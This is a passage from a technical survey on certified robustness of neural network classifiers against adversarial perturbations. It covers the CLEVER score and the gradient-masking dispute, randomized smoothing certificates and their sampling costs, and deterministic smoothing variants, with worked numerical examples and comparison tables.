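5. Divide the margin at the input by this estimate. The score is the result or R, whichever is smaller.

The overall score is the smallest score across all rival classes. In their experiments, Weng and colleagues set R to 5 and computed 512,000 gradients for each rival class.

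For the one-input network from earlier sections, the margin at x = 0.5 is 1.5 and the steepest slope is 1. With R = 5, CLEVER should therefore give a score of about 1.5, which is a valid lower bound because the exact radius is 2.5.

The fourth step is needed because the largest sampled gradient may be smaller than the true maximum. By extreme value theory, the maximum of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, can approach only three types of distribution. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull because gradients within the ball have a finite maximum. In a statistical test, this distribution was compatible with the data for nearly all images. But the test checks only the sampled gradients, so it cannot rule out a small, steep region that the samples missed.

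CLEVER could handle ImageNet networks that were far too large for the exact methods of the time, and its score does not depend on the strength of any attack. In most tests, the score was smaller than the distance attacks found, as a lower bound should be, but there were many exceptions. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the l2 score exceeded the Carlini–Wagner distance for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. In each of these cases, the score must also have exceeded the exact radius for that target.

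Some errors were large. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average l2 score for the runner-up class was 0.599, but the attack succeeded with an average perturbation of only 0.262. The score must therefore have been more than twice the radius for at least one image.

The choice of R may have contributed. In 3,072 dimensions, a uniformly random point in a ball of radius 5 lies within 4.9 of the centre with probability about 10^(−27). Almost all the gradients were therefore taken at points nearly 5 units from the image, although the attack found adversarial examples at about 0.26. If the margin is steeper near the image, these samples are unlikely to show it.

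A later version of the score also uses second derivatives. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, start with the margin g and the gradient norm b at the input itself. If a is the largest norm of the Hessian within distance R, a perturbation of size s lowers the margin by at most bs + as²/2. The margin therefore stays positive as long as s is below

(−b + √(b² + 2ag)) / a,

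provided that this does not exceed R. For the earlier score t² − 1 at t = 0.5, the margin of the predicted class is 0.75, b is 1 and a is 2. The formula gives 0.5, which is the exact radius, whereas the bound from the largest gradient was about 0.41.

For a real network, *a* must still be estimated from samples, so the result is not certified. On a CIFAR-10 network, neither version was consistently better. The second-order l2 score was higher for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when it was a random class. For random targets, both average scores were below 0.05, while the attack distance averaged 0.264.

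### The dispute over gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without making the model more robust. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows that it can also make CLEVER's estimate too large. Goodfellow's example rounds each input value up to a multiple of 1/255 before passing it to the network. The rounding function is a staircase, so its slope is zero except at the jumps.

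Suppose a model with one input t has margin 1 − t. At t = 0, its radius is 1. With rounding, the margin first reaches zero just above t = 254/255, so the radius is still about 0.996. But the slope is then zero at almost every point, so CLEVER treats the margin as constant and returns its maximum score, R. With R = 5, the score is about five times the exact radius.

CLEVER's theory requires a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase function lacks because it jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep, narrow ramp. The function then meets the requirement, but the ramps can be so narrow that the samples almost certainly miss them. If the ramps fill 10^(−12) of each input's range, the chance that any of 512,000 samples of an MNIST image lands on a ramp in any pixel is about 1 in 2,500. CLEVER can therefore fail even when the arithmetic is exact and all its assumptions hold.

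Goodfellow also argues that the failure can happen by accident on a real computer. For example, a sigmoid unit's response is almost flat for large inputs, and rounding can turn its small gradient into zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user cannot tell a robust model from one with missing gradients. Goodfellow's main objection is that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound".

In their reply, Weng and colleagues say that CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their model processes its inputs. If the model rounds its inputs, the designer can keep the rounding when computing predictions but ignore it when computing gradients, because the rounded input is close to the original. They also note that CLEVER uses the scores before the final softmax or sigmoid, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients.

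This approach was tested on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network, using 100 images and two transformations that mask gradients. The table shows the average l2 scores for the runner-up class.

| Input transformation | CLEVER score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.142 |
| Rounding colours from 8 bits to 3 | 0.102 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 |

Neither transformation raised the score, so the approach prevented these known forms of masking from making the network look more robust. This answers the practical objection for the staircase example and similar cases. The tests do not support Weng and colleagues' broader conclusion that their results remedy Goodfellow's concerns, because a designer can only bypass masking that they know about, and steep regions or saturated units inside a trained network may go unnoticed.

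The approach also computes the gradients of a slightly different function from the one that makes the predictions, so even their exact maximum would not give a certified bound for the deployed model. Running an attack is a useful check because any adversarial example closer than the score proves that the score is too high. If the attack finds none, the score may still be too high, since gradient masking can make both methods fail at once.

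## The radius from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also runs a model on noisy copies of an input, but it produces a certified radius. It replaces the original model, called the base classifier, with a smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier outputs the class that the base classifier predicts most often under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and gives no bound on the base classifier's radius.

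The two radii can be very different. In the earlier example with 784 input dimensions, where the only points of another class form a small ball near x, the base classifier's exact radius is 1. Noise almost never lands in the ball, so the ball has almost no effect on the smoothed classifier's prediction. With σ = 1, a standard sampling run certifies a radius of about 3.8 for the smoothed classifier.

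### The Gaussian guarantee

Let p be the probability that the base classifier returns its most common class, A, under the noise. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) prove that if p exceeds one half, the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere within the l2 distance

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, R is 0.64.

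The proof works by finding, among all classifiers that return A with probability p around x, the one least likely to return A around a perturbed input x + d.

1. At each point, compare the density of the noise centred at x + d with that of the noise centred at x. The ratio rises in the direction of d and stays constant at right angles to it.
2. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests, the worst classifier assigns A to the points where this ratio is lowest. These points form a half-space, so the worst classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to d.
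3. For A to have probability p around x, this boundary must lie σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from x.
4. Moving the input by d brings it closer to the boundary by ‖d‖, so the probability of A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖/σ). This exceeds one half exactly when ‖d‖ is below R.

No one can prove a larger radius from p alone, because the base classifier might be this worst case.

When no class reaches a probability of one half, a second formula can still give a radius. If the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the radius is (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). For example, p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.2 give a radius of 0.29σ.

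Randomized smoothing is also linked to Lipschitz certificates. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) cites a lemma that σ·Φ⁻¹(p) is a 1-Lipschitz function of the input in l2, where p is now the probability of any fixed class. Smoothing therefore produces a Lipschitz score from any model without restricting its layers. The paper extends the lemma to noise levels that differ between regions of the input space.

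### Exact agreement with the linear radius

Suppose the base classifier is a two-class linear model and x is at an exact l2 distance r from its boundary. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it is normal with standard deviation σ. The noisy input therefore stays on the same side with probability p = Φ(r/σ), and the formula gives

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(Φ(r/σ)) = r.

The smoothed classifier makes the same decisions as the linear one, because the noise is equally likely to move the input in either direction. R is therefore the exact radius of both. For the linear model with weights (3, 4), whose l2 radius at (2, 1) is 1.6, p is 0.945 with σ = 1 and 0.9993 with σ = 0.5. R is 1.6 in both cases.

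The same holds for the one-input ReLU network from earlier sections, whose class changes only at 3. At x = 0.5, the formula gives the exact radius of 2.5, because p depends only on the class of each input, not on the scores.

### What sampling costs

For most networks, no one can compute p exactly. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common class, then 100,000 new ones to compute a lower confidence bound on its probability. If the bound is above one half, they use it in the formula in place of p. Otherwise, the procedure abstains. With an error probability of 0.001 per run, at most ten of every 10,000 inputs, on average, would receive a radius that is too large.

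The confidence bound limits the radius even when every copy gets the same class. If all n copies agree and the error probability is α, the bound is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is about 0.99993, so R cannot exceed 3.81σ however far away the boundary is. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes at least 218,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

The next table applies this to the linear model with an exact radius of 1.6. The last column assumes that the share of copies in the top class is as close as possible to p.

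| σ | p | R from the exact p | R from 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 − 8 × 10^(−11) | 1.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.9993 | 1.6 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 0.9452 | 1.6 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.7881 | 1.6 | 1.57 |

More noise raises the limit without making a linear model less accurate, but it does make an image classifier less accurate because it hides what is in the picture. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues were 67% accurate with σ = 0.25 and 44% accurate with σ = 1. They trained the base networks on noisy images. The theorem doesn't require this, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy drops sharply for a network trained only on clean images.

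Certifying one input took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a single GPU. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 ImageNet images, and trains a second model to estimate the radius instead. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes substitutes that need less computation, with marginal guarantees, which hold on average over inputs but not for each input.

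Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, though the procedure abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can use a perturbation slightly smaller than R to bring p close to one half. The sampled classifier will then often abstain, even though the ideal smoothed classifier would still return the right class.

The theorem also assumes noise with unlimited precision. A computer rounds the noisy input, so a maliciously designed base classifier could use the last digits to recover information about the original input. The certificate can then be false.

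### Why the certificate is usually too small

Even with p known exactly, R is usually smaller than the smoothed classifier's exact radius, because real models are rarely the worst case for that p. Suppose a base classifier takes a single number as input and returns A between −1 and 1 and B elsewhere. Its radius at 0 is 1.

| σ | Smoothed class at 0 | R | Exact radius of the smoothed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
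| 0.5 | A | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 1 | A | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 2 | B | 0.60 | infinite |

The formula accounts for the possibility that all of B lies on one side of the input. Here half of B lies on each side, so moving right brings the input closer to one half of B and farther from the other. With σ = 2, A never wins the vote, so the smoothed classifier is constant. But p at 0 is only 0.617, and non-constant smoothed classifiers can also have this value.

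Cohen and colleagues measured the gap between the certified and exact radii on ImageNet by attacking a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25. Among correctly classified and certified images, the attack succeeded on 17% within 1.5 times the certified radius and on 53% within twice that radius. The exact radius was therefore at most twice the certified radius for at least 53% of these images, and the gap is unknown for the rest.

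### Tighter estimates from 2025 and 2026

Some of the gap is statistical and can be reduced without knowing more about the model. The formula with p_A and p_B needs a confidence bound for every class, and the usual correction divides the error probability by the number of classes (1,000 for ImageNet). In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) merge the less common classes, which typically leaves three to five groups. If 10,000 copies all get the same class, dividing by four instead of 1,000 raises the certified radius from 2.99σ to 3.15σ.

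The same paper also derives a larger radius for base models that output probabilities with a known Lipschitz constant. The worst-case classifier jumps from one class to the other at its boundary, which the Lipschitz constant rules out. On a CIFAR-10 network, the adjusted radii were closer to the results of attacks.

However, these adjusted radii are only estimates. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant by gradient ascent, which can miss the steepest point, and they evaluate their formula only at the input instead of throughout the surrounding ball. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a proved upper bound, but for ordinary networks it is too large to be useful. For a ResNet-110 trained with σ = 0.25, the product was about 3 × 10^12, while the estimated local constant was 25. For LiResNet, the Lipschitz network in their experiments, the product was 9 and the estimate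 was 7.9.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) takes a third approach, which measures more about the base model's outputs under noise, namely their variance and the gradient of their average. The method covers models that predict a number, and the radius is the distance within which the smoothed prediction changes by at most a chosen tolerance. For a linear model with slope 1, noise σ = 1 and a tolerance of 2, the variance alone certifies a radius of √(ln 5) ≈ 1.27, while adding the gradient certifies the exact radius, 2. The method doesn't need access to the model's parameters, but in practice both quantities are estimated from samples, so the guarantee is again probabilistic. The result doesn't carry over directly to classification.

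### Computing the vote exactly

If the model's structure makes p computable, sampling is unnecessary. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) compute p for sums of one-split trees, or stumps, in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*. They group the stumps by coordinate, so each group's output is a step function of one noisy number. The normal distribution gives the probability of each step. Since the noise in different coordinates is independent, the algorithm can add the groups one at a time and keep a table of the probability of every possible total. The leaf values lie on a grid, typically of 100 steps, which keeps the table small.

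For example, a base classifier might take the majority vote of three stumps, each voting for A if its own coordinate is positive. At (1, 1, 1) with σ = 1, each stump votes for A with probability 0.841, so the majority votes for A with probability 0.932, and R is 1.49. The base classifier's exact radius is √2 ≈ 1.41, since two coordinates must fall to zero to change its output. The smoothed classifier's exact radius is √3 ≈ 1.73, because the nearest point where its classes tie is the origin. The certificate R is deterministic here, but it understates the smoothed classifier's radius and overstates the base classifier's.

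Checking the original ensemble's l2 radius is NP-complete in general. For the smoothed version, which had over 500 stumps, the check took about 1.2 seconds in total for about 2,000 images of handwritten 2s and 6s.

For arbitrary networks, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, replace added noise with random splitting. Suppose all pixels lie between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the method works as follows:

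1. For each pixel i, draw a threshold s_i uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least 0.5. If s_i is below 1, it splits the pixel's range in two.
2. Replace the pixel by the midpoint of the part that contains it. If there is no split, this is 0.5.
3. Classify the resulting image, and record how often each class wins over all the random thresholds.

If an attacker changes pixel i by δ_i, its replacement value changes only when the threshold falls between the old and new values, which happens with probability |δ_i|/(2λ). The probability that any pixel's replacement changes is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). Each class's share of the votes can therefore change by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), so the top class stays ahead while ‖δ‖₁ is below λ(p_A − p_B). For λ = 1 and shares of 0.7 and 0.2, the certified l1 radius is 0.5.

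Because this argument adds up probabilities, it holds even if the thresholds are not independent. A single random number can therefore set them all, with a fixed offset for each pixel. In an image file with 256 brightness levels, only 2λ·255 values of that number need to be checked, and running the network once for each gives the exact vote. With independent thresholds, the number of combinations would grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

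Ordinary additive noise doesn't allow this shortcut. Levine and Feizi give the example of a classifier that tests whether z1 exceeds z2 by more than 0.4. Adding the same random number to both coordinates leaves their difference unchanged, so the noise doesn't smooth the classifier.

On CIFAR-10, at the largest noise level tested, splitting took about 3,100 network runs and 0.41 seconds per image, compared with 100,000 runs and 13.44 seconds for uniform noise. At an l1 radius of 4, splitting certified 36% of images, compared with 27% for uniform noise. The certified radius is still a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's radius, and it applies only to perturbed images whose pixel values are among the 256 levels. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022) extends the method to lp distances with p below 1, but Levine and Feizi left other norms, such as l2, as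 an open question.

### Smoothing, verification and Lipschitz networks

The table compares four ways to certify an image classifier, using examples from this and earlier sections.

| | Verification | Lipschitz networks | Gaussian smoothing | Deterministic l1 smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier certified | The given network | A network built with a known constant | The smoothed version of any model | The smoothed version of any model |
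| Cost per input | Seconds to hours, with timeouts | One network run | About 100,000 runs | 2λ·255 runs |
| Model size | Full radius searches: hundreds of units. Single distances: up to 138 million parameters in easy cases | Up to 2 billion parameters | Any model that can run often enough | Any model that can run often enough |
| Norms | Mostly l-infinity, also l1 and l2 | Mostly l2, with special designs for l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
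| Guarantee | Deterministic; can approach the exact radius | Deterministic lower bound | Lower bound with a stated probability | Deterministic lower bound |

Brau and colleagues argue that smoothing's heavy computation and probabilistic guarantees strongly hinder its use, and that Lipschitz networks avoid both problems. But smoothing gives much better certified accuracy on ImageNet. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported a smoothed ResNet-50 with 57% accuracy and 37% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1. LipNeXt reached only 41.0% and 22.4%. The smoothing figures come from a sample of 500 images, but sampling error can't explain such a large difference.

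Like other l2 certificates, Gaussian smoothing is much weaker against l-infinity perturbations. To cover changes of up to 8/255 per coordinate, the l2 radius must be 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet, but smoothing with σ = 1 and 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 3.8. The required radius is smaller for inputs with fewer features. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 65% on one dataset after converting an l-infinity limit of 0.05 to an l2 radius.

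Smoothing can also cover changes that no single norm describes. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify safety filters against attackers who change both the words of a prompt and the pixels of an image. They prove that separate certificates for text and image don't together give a joint one, because a pair of changes can flip the decision even if each is within its own certified limit. They instead apply the Neyman–Pearson argument to both kinds of noise at once.
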